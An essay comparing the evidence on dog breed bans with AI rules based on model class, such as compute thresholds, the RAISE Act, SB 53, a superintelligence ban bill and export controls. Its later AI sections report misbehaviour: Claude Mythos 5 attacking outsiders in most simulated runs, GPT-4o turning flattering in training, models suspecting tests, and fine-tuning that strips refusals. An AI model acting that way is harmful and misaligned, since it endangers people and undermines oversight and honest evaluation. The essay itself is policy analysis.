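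Elliott, a journalist at the radio station LBC, reports 29,400 offences in 2025, based on a newspaper's requests to the police. That is 10% lower than Countryfile's figure for 2024, but the two sets of requests may have covered different forces or offences. The newspaper's total for 2020 was 16,040, so its count rose by 83% in five years. Figures from a single force at least avoid mixing different requests. Devon and Cornwall Police recorded 968 offences in 2023, 1,219 in 2024 and 1,265 in 2025.

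The Independent's *XL bully owner savaged in garden by dog hits out* reports that 32 police forces recorded 23,064 dog attacks in the first year of the XL bully ban, slightly more than the year before. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that more attacks happened. The article notes that prosecutors' guidance changed during that year, making it easier for attacks on other dogs to lead to a court case. Publicity about the ban may also have made people more willing to call the police.

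These totals also cover dogs of every breed, because officers don't have to record the breed. Cleveland Police searched their records for the first year of the ban by keyword and found XL Bullies mentioned in 4 of 376 offences. West Midlands Police recorded 74 offences involving XL Bullies in 2024, 65 involving Staffordshire bull terriers and 60 involving German shepherds, according to The Independent. Officers in Cleveland may have left the breed out of their records more often.

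Hospital admissions are more consistent. In England, dogs put almost 9,300 people in hospital in 2022–23, according to Webb, in *RoSPA urges ‘real action’ after report’s dog bite warning*, and almost 11,000 in 2023–24, according to the BBC. Tierwelt's *Hundebisse* (2026), which summarises the report of a government taskforce on dog ownership, gives a figure of 10,787 for 2024–25. All these figures include people whom a dog struck or knocked over without biting. Hospital years start in April, so 2024–25 was the first to fall entirely under the ban. Admissions that year were slightly lower than in 2023–24 but about 16% higher than in 2022–23.

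The taskforce points out that English admissions rose by 77% between 2010–11 and 2024–25, while the number of dogs in the UK rose by 35%, from 8.2 million to 11.1 million. Admissions per dog therefore rose by about 31%. But PDSA (2025), the veterinary charity whose survey produced the 11.1 million figure, says its estimates have a margin of error, and the charity Dogs Trust (2026) puts the current number at around 13 million. If that figure and the earlier 8.2 million are both right, admissions per dog rose by only about 12%.

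Even perfect figures for all dogs might not show whether the ban worked. The UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026) says that owners registered over 57,000 XL Bullies for exemption, about 0.5% of the country's dogs. If an XL Bully were ten times as likely as another dog to put someone in hospital, XL Bullies would cause about 5% of admissions. A ban could prevent at most that 5%, even if every XL Bully disappeared and nobody bought another dog. Admissions rose by about 18% in 2023–24, and most of that year came before the ban. So neither a rise in total admissions nor the small fall since then shows whether the ban has worked.

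The ban has also barely reduced the number of XL Bullies so far. Owners had only 406 put down under the government's compensation scheme, and The Independent reports that police forces put down more than 800 dogs in the first year. Nearly all the others are still legal pets and go without a muzzle at home. Patrick O'Hara, a police lead on dangerous dogs, said in January 2025 that the police would probably see "generational change" over the lifetime of a dog rather than a difference from one year to the next.

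Deaths matter most, but there are too few of them to show quickly whether a ban has worked. Before the XL Bully ban, James McNally told a House of Commons committee that deaths had been steady at about three a year and then rose to ten. The BBC gives an official count of seven for England and Wales, and calls it an underestimate. If the underlying rate is seven a year, chance alone will produce anything from two to twelve deaths in most years. A ban that prevented three of those seven deaths each year could therefore have no detectable effect for a long time.

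XL Bullies have continued to kill people since the ban. One of Angeline Mahal's own dogs killed her in Hornchurch in May 2024, and another XL Bully killed 19-year-old Morgan Dorsett in Bristol in February 2025. Nobody expected the ban to prevent every death with so many dogs exempt, and we can't tell from these cases how many people would have died without it. Official death records won't settle that either, because doctors rarely write the dog's breed on a death certificate, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics.

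McNally also told the MPs that bites and deaths caused by the types banned in 1991 had gone down, while attacks by dogs in general had gone up. Both could be true, and the first would be unsurprising, since fewer pit bulls should mean fewer bites by pit bulls. The ban made the public safer only if the dogs people bought instead did less harm.

The Animal Sentience Committee (2025), which advises the government on how its policies affect animal welfare, complained of an "evidence void" behind the law. It noted that the government had planned for about 10,000 XL Bullies but found more than 50,000, and that nobody keeps a reliable record of bites by breed. The committee supports inquest-like investigations after serious bites, with DNA samples from the dog and an account of what led up to the attack. The government replied that it had acted because attacks were rising and XL Bullies were involved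 in a disproportionate share, but accepted that its evidence was limited.

### How many dogs must a ban remove to prevent one injury?

Doctors sometimes describe a drug by its "number needed to treat", which is how many patients have to take it for one to benefit. Patronek and colleagues adapted this idea to breed bans in 2010. Wyker and Gupta use their method, assume that the banned breed causes 15% of bites, and conclude that a town would have to ban 6,667 dogs to prevent one emergency visit a year.

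They don't spell out the calculation, but this one gives the same answer:

1 / (0.15 × 0.001) ≈ 6,667

Here 0.001 seems to be a resident's chance of needing emergency treatment for a dog bite in a given year, about 1 in 1,000 in their data. A ban that eliminated 15% of these visits would prevent 0.15 visits per 1,000 residents a year, or one for every 6,667 residents. If they got the number this way, it refers to the people a ban would have to cover, not the dogs it would have to remove.

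The number of dogs could be far smaller. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 25,000 dogs, and 5% of them, or 1,250, belong to the banned breed. If that breed causes 15 of the town's 100 dog-related emergency visits a year, removing all 1,250 dogs would prevent 15 visits a year, or one for every 83 dogs.

Most owners would probably get another dog instead. The town's other 23,750 dogs cause 85 visits a year, so 1,250 ordinary replacements would cause about 4.5. The ban would then prevent 10.5 visits a year rather than 15, or one for every 119 dogs banned. The figures are invented, but they show that the answer depends heavily on how many dogs of the breed there are, a number the formula leaves out.

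Wyker and Gupta also say that the number of dogs needed would grow "exponentially" with each further visit prevented. On their own assumptions, it would grow proportionally, so preventing two visits would take twice as many dogs as preventing one.

A correct version of the number would still be useful, because it would show how many harmless dogs a ban affects for each injury it prevents. But whether 119 dogs is too many depends on what happens to them. A ban does much more harm if the police have to take 119 pets from their owners and kill them than if breeders have to produce 119 puppies of a different breed. It also matters how long the dogs would have lived. If each would have lived for ten years, the same ban prevents about one emergency visit for every 12 dogs over their lifetimes. The calculation also counts a visit for a few stitches the same as one for a torn face.

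### Brown's objections to the case against bans

Brown was writing before the XL Bully ban. Her main complaint is that animal charities and vets use bad arguments against breed bans.

One such argument is that no robust scientific evidence shows that some types of dog do more damage than others. Brown replies that this confuses a lack of evidence with evidence that there is no difference. She argues that we don't need a randomised trial to know that a pit bull can do more damage than a toy poodle, just as we don't need one to know that a parachute helps when you jump out of a plane. She is right about dogs of such different sizes, but her argument doesn't help much in comparing a pit bull with a Labrador, because we can't tell which can do more damage just by looking at them.

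Another argument is that injuries have gone up since the law came in. The RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, pointed out that hospital admissions for dog bites rose by 154% between 1999 and 2019, despite the ban on four types. Brown answers that we can conclude little from this unless we know how many more dogs there were. Without the ban, admissions might have risen even further.

BVA and BSAVA, the veterinary associations that want the ban repealed, have slightly better evidence. They cite a hospital study from the first five years of the Dangerous Dogs Act that found no significant reduction in bites. But this was another simple before-and-after comparison, and it may have been too small to detect a reduction. The Act affected an estimated 10,000 pit bulls in all of Britain, so even if the ban worked, the number of bite patients at any one hospital would probably not have fallen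 much.

Brown's best objection concerns base rates. The RSPCA reported that between 1989 and 2017, 62 dogs were involved in 48 deaths, and that 53 of the dogs did not belong to a banned type. These figures don't prove that the law targets the wrong dogs, because the other nine are about one in seven, and banned types surely made up far less than a seventh of Britain's dogs.

This comparison may overstate how dangerous each dog of a banned type is. The police examine a dog closely after it has killed someone, but they may never notice an illegal pit bull that behaves well, so the banned types may be more common than anyone knows. Undercounting can't explain the whole difference, though. With a dog population of around 8 million, there would have to be more than a million dogs of banned types for their share of deaths to match their share of dogs.

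So these dogs seem to have killed more people than we would expect from their numbers. We can't tell from this whether the cause is the dogs' temperament, their strength, or the kind of person who keeps a banned dog illegally. We also can't tell whether the law worked, because the count starts in 1989, two years before the ban, and doesn't separate deaths before the ban from those after it. Perfect enforcement would have kept at most nine of the 62 dogs out of these attacks.

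Brown also collected the breeds named in Wikipedia's list of fatal attacks in the UK since 1980. Staffordshire bull terriers, which are legal, were involved in 12 deaths, more than any other breed, and pit bulls and German shepherds in six each. Apart from three deaths involving Jack Russells and one involving a Lakeland terrier, nearly all the dogs were large or powerful. As Brown says, we can't rank the breeds without knowing how common each one is. But the list supports a rule about size and strength more than it supports the Act's choice of breeds.

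Finally, she objects to the claim that a friendly dog of a banned type doesn't "deserve" to die, because the law is meant to prevent injuries, not to punish dogs, and dogs can't deserve punishment anyway. I think the charities' point still holds if they reword it. Killing a harmless pet hurts both the dog and its owner, so a government needs good evidence of a benefit to justify it.

### Why counting all bites can miss the severe ones

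A group of dogs that is only slightly more dangerous than others on average can still be heavily overrepresented among the most dangerous dogs, as the earlier bell-curve example showed. A ban might therefore prevent a good share of severe injuries while hardly changing the total number of bites.

Suppose a region has 1,000 emergency visits for dog bites a year, 20 of which lead to a hospital stay. One breed causes 30 of the visits and 5 of the hospital stays. If a ban eliminates the breed and nobody replaces the dogs, visits fall by 3% and hospital stays by 25%. Wyker and Gupta's method would probably not detect the 3% fall in visits, and anyone who read their result would conclude that the ban had achieved nothing.

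Counting only severe injuries creates a different problem. With about 20 hospital stays a year, the number typically varies by four or five from year to year by chance, about as much as the ban would change it. Researchers would have to combine many regions or years. A 25% fall in hospital stays would then stand out, whereas a 3% fall in visits would still be easy to confuse with a small change in the number of dogs.

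Hogue and colleagues object to relying on hospital admissions because large, powerful dogs cause worse wounds and so account for a larger share of admissions than of bites. They want to reduce all bites, not just those that lead to a hospital stay. That is reasonable, but someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths and disfigurement needs to measure how severe the wounds are.

No study described here compares changes in severe injuries by breed after a ban with changes in a similar place that had no ban. For now, there is fairly strong evidence against the idea that breed bans greatly reduce bites in general, but much less evidence about whether they prevent some of the worst attacks.

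### Rules for every owner

Duncan-Sutherland, Lissaman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of dog bite prevention strategies*, reviewed 43 studies of ways to prevent bites and aggression. Fifteen concerned dog-control laws, such as leash rules, the control of strays and penalties for owners. The researchers conclude that such laws can reduce bites and that breed-specific laws had less of an effect. They recommend tighter restrictions on all dogs instead of restrictions based on breed alone.

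This is the best evidence that general rules work better than bans, but it isn't strong. The review included studies of every design, even the kind of simple comparison that was misleading in Odense. It also compared results from different places and periods, and a leash law in a town with many strays may achieve more than either kind of law would in a British suburb. Leash laws also apply to every dog from the first day, so their effect is easier to detect than that of a ban on a few rare breeds.

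The results for other measures were mixed. Intensive education for adults may help, but one study found that teaching children did not. Neutering may reduce bites by reducing the number of dogs, though its effect on aggression was unclear. Studies of dog training, which many campaigners recommend as the alternative to bans, were mostly of low quality and inconclusive.

Opponents of breed bans cite Calgary, in Canada, more than any other example. Maher, a criminologist at the University of South Wales, studied it in a report for the RSPCA, along with Ireland, Vienna, Multnomah County in Oregon and the Australian state of Victoria. Calgary has no breed restrictions. Every dog needs a licence, and the city encourages owners to neuter their dogs, limits how many they may keep, and requires leads in many public places. Officials classify dogs that cause trouble by what they did, and impose stricter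 conditions on "nuisance" and "vicious" dogs. Maher attributes the city's high licensing rate to incentives, easy registration and firm enforcement.

Calgary reports that aggressive incidents have declined, and Hogue and colleagues say that bites fell after the city adopted a new by-law in 2021. But this evidence has the same weakness as the 15% fall in Odense, because nobody knows what would have happened without the by-law. The pandemic also changed how people and dogs spent their time in those years. Maher chose Calgary for close study because it already had a reputation for success. If you pick the city with the best results out of many, some of its success will probably be luck.

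Licensing can also distort the bite rate. If a city divides the number of bites by the number of licensed dogs, the rate falls when more owners get licences, even if dogs bite as often as before.

The other places Maher studied combine breed rules with general ones. In Vienna, people need a licence to keep a dog of a listed breed, and the city can refuse it if they fail a test or have a criminal record. Ireland and Victoria also use both breed and behaviour to decide which dogs are dangerous. Of the 114 countries and regions whose rules Maher reviewed, 36% had only general rules and 21% banned some breeds. About half of those with bans also had other breed restrictions. This shows that governments have alternatives to a ban, but not which one prevents the most injuries.

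Section 3 of Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act already makes it an offence to let a dog of any breed get dangerously out of control, with a prison sentence of up to 14 years. Hospital admissions have risen under section 3 just as they have under the breed ban in section 1. The rise is no stronger as evidence against the ban than against section 3, so it is more sensible to conclude that it doesn't prove either rule ineffective.

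Evidence from repeals needs the same caution. The dog behaviourist Jo-Rosie Haffenden told Countryfile that Italy, the Netherlands and parts of Canada saw no increase in bites or deaths after repealing pit bull bans. That would be useful evidence if researchers had compared these places with others that kept their bans. A repeal, like a ban, also takes years to change which dogs people own.

The UK government paid for research into owner-based measures, published in 2021. Nottingham Trent University's *Study suggests responsible ownership is key to preventing dog attacks* (2022) lists the research's proposals, which include compulsory courses for owners who break the rules, modelled on speed awareness courses for drivers, and a legal duty on authorities to enforce dog law. A follow-up taskforce made 20 recommendations, and its priorities include consistent data, better training for enforcement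 officers and campaigns aimed at adults. The taskforce didn't consider whether to keep the breed ban because that was outside its remit.

Most of these ideas are sensible, and better data would also help settle the argument about bans. But courses for dog owners modelled on speed awareness courses are as untested as the XL Bully ban was in 2023. They would be much easier to test than a national ban, which is hard to introduce area by area. Some councils, chosen by lottery, could start the courses a year or two before others, and researchers could compare bites in the two groups.

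### Assessing one dog at a time

The most precise alternative to a breed ban would be to identify the individual dogs that are likely to hurt someone. English courts already try to do this when they decide whether to spare a dog of a banned type, but Hogue and colleagues describe how poor the methods are. An assessor may startle the dog with a loud noise, show it a child-sized doll or take away its food bowl with an artificial hand, and judge from its reactions how it would behave in ordinary life. UK assessors need no particular training and don't have to use a standard test.

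Animal shelters use similar tests to decide which dogs to rehome, but these predict very little about how a dog will behave in its new home. One study looked at 37 factors that rehoming staff considered important and found evidence linking only four of them to human safety.

Hogue and colleagues propose assessing dogs with structured professional judgement, a method forensic psychologists use to assess whether a person is likely to become violent. The assessor gathers facts about each risk factor on a fixed, research-supported list, then judges the case as a whole. For a dog, the list would cover the owner and the home as well as the animal. Some factors, such as the dog's history, can't change, but others can, so the assessor can also suggest what to do. A dog that is safe with an experienced adult may need a different home if a toddler moves in.

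This seems better than letting each assessor improvise, and it addresses a weakness of breed laws, which ignore the owner and the home. But Hogue and colleagues propose the method and don't report a trial of it. Even for human violence, reviews suggest that structured judgement predicts only about as well as a statistical formula. Hogue and colleagues also say that research on dog bites offers good evidence for very few risk factors, so it isn't obvious what should go on the list.

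Even an excellent test would flag mostly harmless dogs in the general population, because dangerous dogs are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 dogs will seriously injure someone, and that a test correctly identifies 90% of these dogs and 90% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 dogs, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, but also 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged dogs would be dangerous, so a government that restricted them all would burden thousands of owners of harmless dogs, much as a breed ban does.

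The same test would be far more useful for dogs that have already bitten someone. If 200 out of 1,000 such dogs would go on to cause a serious injury, the test would flag 180 of them and 80 of the other 800, so about 69% of the flagged dogs would be dangerous. A court could reasonably act on that, but it would be too late to prevent the first bite.

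## What do breed bans suggest about regulating AI by model class?

A model class is a group of AI models that a rule covers because they share a feature, usually the amount of computation used to train them. Most laws that single out a model class require developers to test, publish or report, and do not ban any models outright. These laws are more like a rule that every large dog must be assessed than like the XL Bully ban, so the evidence on breed bans only partly applies to them. It applies more directly to two American measures from 2026, a bill that would outlaw whole kinds of AI system and an order that led a company to withdraw two named models.

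### Where existing laws draw the line

Lawmakers count training computation, or "compute", in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A developer can estimate the total before training starts with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. Predicting each fragment takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes four more, which gives the 6. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion text fragments would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train.

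That is just over 10^25, the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act. (A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule.) The threshold in California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is ten times higher. The same model would need, say, twice as many weights and five times as much text to cross it. New York's RAISE Act now covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

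| Law | Who crosses the line | What that triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
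| | The same developers, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and assess catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two groups as in California | Disclosures, incident reports and, for the larger developers, published safety frameworks |

New York first defined large developers by their spending on computation. Amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A revenue test is easy to check, but a new company with billions in investment and little revenue would escape the stricter duties, however powerful its model.

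In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can argue that it is an exception. That is more generous than Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act, under which a keeper can rebut the presumption by arguing that the dog isn't a pit bull, but not by arguing that it is harmless. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results and number of users.

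A rule that only triggers tests can work with a much cruder label than a ban can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 models cross a compute threshold and two of them are dangerous. A ban would also remove the 38 harmless models. If each model instead had to take a $2 million test that catches three quarters of dangerous models and raises no false alarms, the rule would cost $80 million, catch 1.5 dangerous models on average and leave all the harmless ones in use. The low accuracy of breed labels is therefore a weaker objection to compute thresholds that only trigger tests than to breed bans.

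Someone still has to act on the results. SB 53 mostly holds large developers to safety frameworks they write themselves. The European Commission can go further and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but by then it would be judging that model individually.

### Measures closer to a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill has two definitions of superintelligence, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. One is a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The other is a system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Lawmakers in Britain have a bill with a similar aim, according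 to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

The bill would also make American developers halt work on any system above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. The EU uses the same threshold, but it requires developers whose models reach it to test them rather than stop work.

A further ban covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill lists six, and a system that displays even one would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed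 by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three others: deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use, because the sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. That seems right, given the wording. "Deceive humans" may be even broader, since any chatbot that can play a convincing liar in a story can deceive. A model would need only one of these abilities to be covered, whereas a dog needs a substantial number of the listed features to count as an XL Bully.

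In another way the list is fairer than a breed list, because officials could test each model for each trait. Oddly, though, a model with the first trait, the ability to automate AI research, would be illegal because of what later models built with its help might do. The closest parallel in dog law is the ban on breeding from pit bulls, which also concerns the next generation.

The American government has already forced a company to withdraw models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States, among them some of Anthropic's own staff. The restriction applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no reliable way to tell which users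 were American.

The government hasn't disclosed the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders can't check what standard the two models failed to meet. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). In effect, it accepted the safeguards as the British government accepts muzzles on exempted XL Bullies. An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes Fable as a limited version of Mythos, so Fable was already partly restricted before Anthropic added these safeguards.

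A separate executive order, signed on 2 June, defines a class by what models can do. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order instructs national security agencies to build a classified test of cyber abilities, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the resulting framework. The framework is officially voluntary, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it is compulsory in practice, because within weeks the government had revoked public access to Fable and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

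Testing a model's abilities directly is more accurate than counting the operations used to train it. But developers can estimate the operation count before paying for training, by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, just as British dog owners can measure their dogs against the XL Bully standard. If the test is secret, developers can't check their plans against it.

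### Breed bans and model classes compared

| | Breed bans | Rules for model classes |
|---|---|---|
| What the label stands for | Temperament, or strength | Capability, and through it risk |
| Doubtful members | Crossbred dogs | Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models |
| Substitutes | Similar legal dogs | Models just under the line, or from abroad |
| Severe harm | A few deaths a year | Perhaps nothing for years, then many victims at once |
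| Revising the list | Slow, with poor data | Urgent, because training methods keep improving |
| What the label reveals about one individual | Little | A great deal for an exact version, much less for a wide class |

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Combining two imprecise proxies this way loses a lot of information. Suppose compute correlates at 0.8 with capability, capability correlates at 0.5 with harm, and compute affects harm only through capability. The correlation between compute and harm is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so compute explains 0.4², or 16%, of the variation in harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

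More compute lowers a model's prediction error quite smoothly, but practical abilities can arrive in jumps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Small versions could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as either right or wrong. Either way, a legislature can't work out in advance how much compute a dangerous ability requires.

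A model's training compute is more like a dog's size and strength than its temperament. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the main training run, on general text. Post-training has typically needed far less computation, but GPT-4o became flattering during it. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. A compute threshold would almost certainly treat those two models the same way.

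That makes a compute threshold easier to defend than a breed list. Rebecca Brown's reason for judging dogs by their build applies here too, since a threshold can limit how much damage an attack does, however likely the attack is. Compute thresholds are the AI equivalent of the German states' rules for dogs over 40 cm and 20 kg. They are a less direct measure, though, because a dog's weight contributes to the injury, while a badly trained model can use 10^26 operations and still be weak.

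### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

Crossbred dogs cause trouble for breed laws, and AI has at least three equivalents.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often with very little compute. SB 53 counts compute from both the original training run and later changes, but it treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself used enough to meet the law's threshold. Someone who downloads a published model and spends a few thousand dollars removing its refusals therefore has none of a frontier developer's duties. Under European Commission guidelines, whoever modifies a model is responsible as a new developer if the change takes more than about a third of the original compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, that would be 10^25, vastly more than is needed to change a disposition. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed,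 also set a high threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations.

Merging combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them, and is the closest thing in AI to crossing two dogs. It takes hardly any computation. A regulator could count the merged model's computation as almost nothing, as the total for its larger parent, or as the sum for both parents, and the choice could decide whether the model crosses the regulatory threshold.

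Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, while California's law doesn't mention them explicitly, according to JD Supra. The amended act follows California's definition, so it seems to have lost this provision. That looks like a mistake, because a distilled model can pick up a great deal from the model it imitates, using much less compute. Belyaev's fox pups, by contrast, didn't take on the temperament of their foster mothers.

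### Substitutes, rare harms and changing lines

After Britain banned pit bulls, the XL Bully became popular, though nobody has shown that the ban caused this. An AI developer can similarly avoid a rule based on training compute by staying just below its threshold. If many did, researchers would find an unusual cluster of models slightly below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. They could check for one wherever developers disclose their training compute.

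Unlike dogs of a legal breed, models below a compute threshold can keep getting stronger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer who always stayed just below 10^25 operations would match today's 10^26 models after about 30 months (9 × log₂(10)). The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would probably slow this progress, since researchers use large training runs to find better methods, but it wouldn't stop it.

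People could also turn to foreign models. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a new AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but objects to a permanent ban by one country. His objection has some force, because a country that bans a breed can check dogs at the border, whereas anyone with an internet connection can download a foreign model whose weights are public. The bill's sponsors do want the government to seek agreements with other countries, and the ban's effect might depend mostly on whether the government secured them.

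Harm from AI models is even harder to count than harm from dogs. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If 30 models were each used for a year, and each had a 9.5% chance of causing such an incident, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). A clean record therefore can't rule out a risk of almost one in ten per model per year, which most people would find unacceptable. The incidents also wouldn't be independent, because every copy of a model has the same fault.

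Waiting for deaths to fall, as British researchers are doing with the XL Bully ban, would therefore be a poor way to judge a rule about catastrophic AI risks. Researchers will have to rely more on simulated tests, which can put a model in the same dangerous situation a thousand times without hurting anyone, though newer models often suspect they are being tested.

A compute threshold also goes out of date much faster than a list of breeds. A bull mastiff is about as strong now as it was in 1991. But if the nine-month doubling has continued, performance that took 10^26 operations to reach in October 2023 would have taken about 5 × 10^24 in December 2026, half the EU's threshold. President Biden used the 10^26 figure in an executive order in October 2023, since revoked. The compute used for leading models also grew four- or fivefold a year until at least May 2024. At fourfold a year, a threshold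 that marked the leading models in 2023 would have had to rise 64-fold in three years to keep doing so.

A line set at a fixed number won't work for long, and which way a legislature should move it depends on what it fears. If it fears a particular ability, such as helping a novice build a weapon, it should lower the line as that ability gets cheaper to train. If it fears that the newest models will have abilities nobody has seen before, it should raise the line to keep pace with the most advanced models.

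The drafts of SB 1047 show lawmakers struggling with this. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computing. It would therefore have covered newer models that reached the same performance with less computing. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have covered fewer models as computing got cheaper.

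Several laws let officials revise the class of models they regulate without a new statute. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold. New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bill from the Office of Rep. Lieu, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the Department of Homeland Security to update its definitions of the covered companies and technology every year.

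Germany's Constitutional Court imposed a similar duty on parliament for its dog law, but nobody was collecting reliable data on bites. The AI laws have a better chance of producing reliable data, because developers above the threshold must report serious incidents. Regulators would also need to know how many tasks each model had performed. Otherwise the most used model would look the most dangerous, as German shepherds did in the bite totals for German cities.

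### Where the comparison fails

The best argument against breed bans is that they punish many harmless dogs for the sake of a few dangerous ones, since breed explains only about 9% of the variation in dogs' behaviour. This argument doesn't apply to a ban on one exact version of an AI model, because all copies of that version have the same dispositions, and if a careful test shows the version to be dangerous, all of them are.

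The objection that breed is a poor guide to an individual dog's behavior also applies to a class as wide as "every model trained with more than 10^25 operations", whose members come from different companies and training methods. It applies to product names too. "Claude" is more like a breed than an individual, and even "Mythos" covers both a model that attacked in most simulated runs and one that hardly ever did. A ban on named models would have to identify the exact weights, since a company can call a model whatever it likes, and it would need updating with every release.

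A mistaken ban on a model is also easier to undo than a mistaken breed ban, because a dog that the police have put down can't be brought back. Anthropic restored access to Fable and Mythos on 1 July, less than three weeks after switching them off. Users lost some time and the company lost money. Being able to reverse a ban favours acting earlier on weaker evidence, as long as the ban is temporary and someone has to review it. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has an end point of this kind, but the bill's ban on superintelligence doesn't.

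For AI models, instructions, tools and fine-tuning take the place of rearing. A model that can only write text can do less damage than the same model with access to email and a bank account, just as a fenced dog can do less than a loose one. But rearing takes months and has lasting effects on a dog, while a deployer can change a model's instructions in seconds and use different ones for each customer. In the replays of the July 2026 attack, a clear prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in most runs, although its training compute had not changed. The effects of fine-tuning last longer than those of instructions and pass to every later copy, so fine-tuning is more like a combination of rearing and breeding.

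### Thresholds, companies or uses

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that these thresholds are crude. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look, and that compute alone shouldn't determine what a developer has to do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* agrees, and calls for a way to update the threshold. Compute suits this job because developers can estimate it beforehand, regulators can check it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

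A filter can work even if many of the models it catches are safe, but it fails if it misses too many dangerous ones. To estimate how many it misses, regulators would have to test models on both sides of its threshold. Suppose 2 of the 40 models above the threshold were dangerous, and a random sample suggested that 6 of the 2,000 below it were too. Models above the threshold would then be about 17 times as likely to be dangerous as those below, but the filter would still miss three quarters of the dangerous models. Dog researchers rarely had evidence like this, because few places record how many dogs of each breed they have. A government could get it for models by paying to test a few dozen randomly chosen ones a year.

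Another option is to regulate companies. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed rules that would apply to developers based on features such as how much they spend on AI research. Many risks arise inside a company before it releases anything, for instance if thieves steal the weights or if staff use an unfinished model for their own research. A company would also find it harder to stay under a threshold for total spending than under one for a single training run. California and New York already take this approach partly, by using a revenue test. The equivalent for dogs would be to license large breeders and inspect their kennels.

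Knowing who developed a model may not help much in predicting how it behaves. In the AI Security Institute's simulated tests, the average attack rate was 13.9% for Anthropic's five models and 13.0% for OpenAI's three, and each company had made one model that attacked often and one that never did. Eight models are too few to prove the point, but they suggest that regulators who write rules for companies should focus on how a developer works, and shouldn't treat its models as safe because it is reputable. The most useful evidence would show whether developers with better testing and security have fewer incidents for the amount their models are used, and how often dangerous models come from companies too small for the rules to cover.

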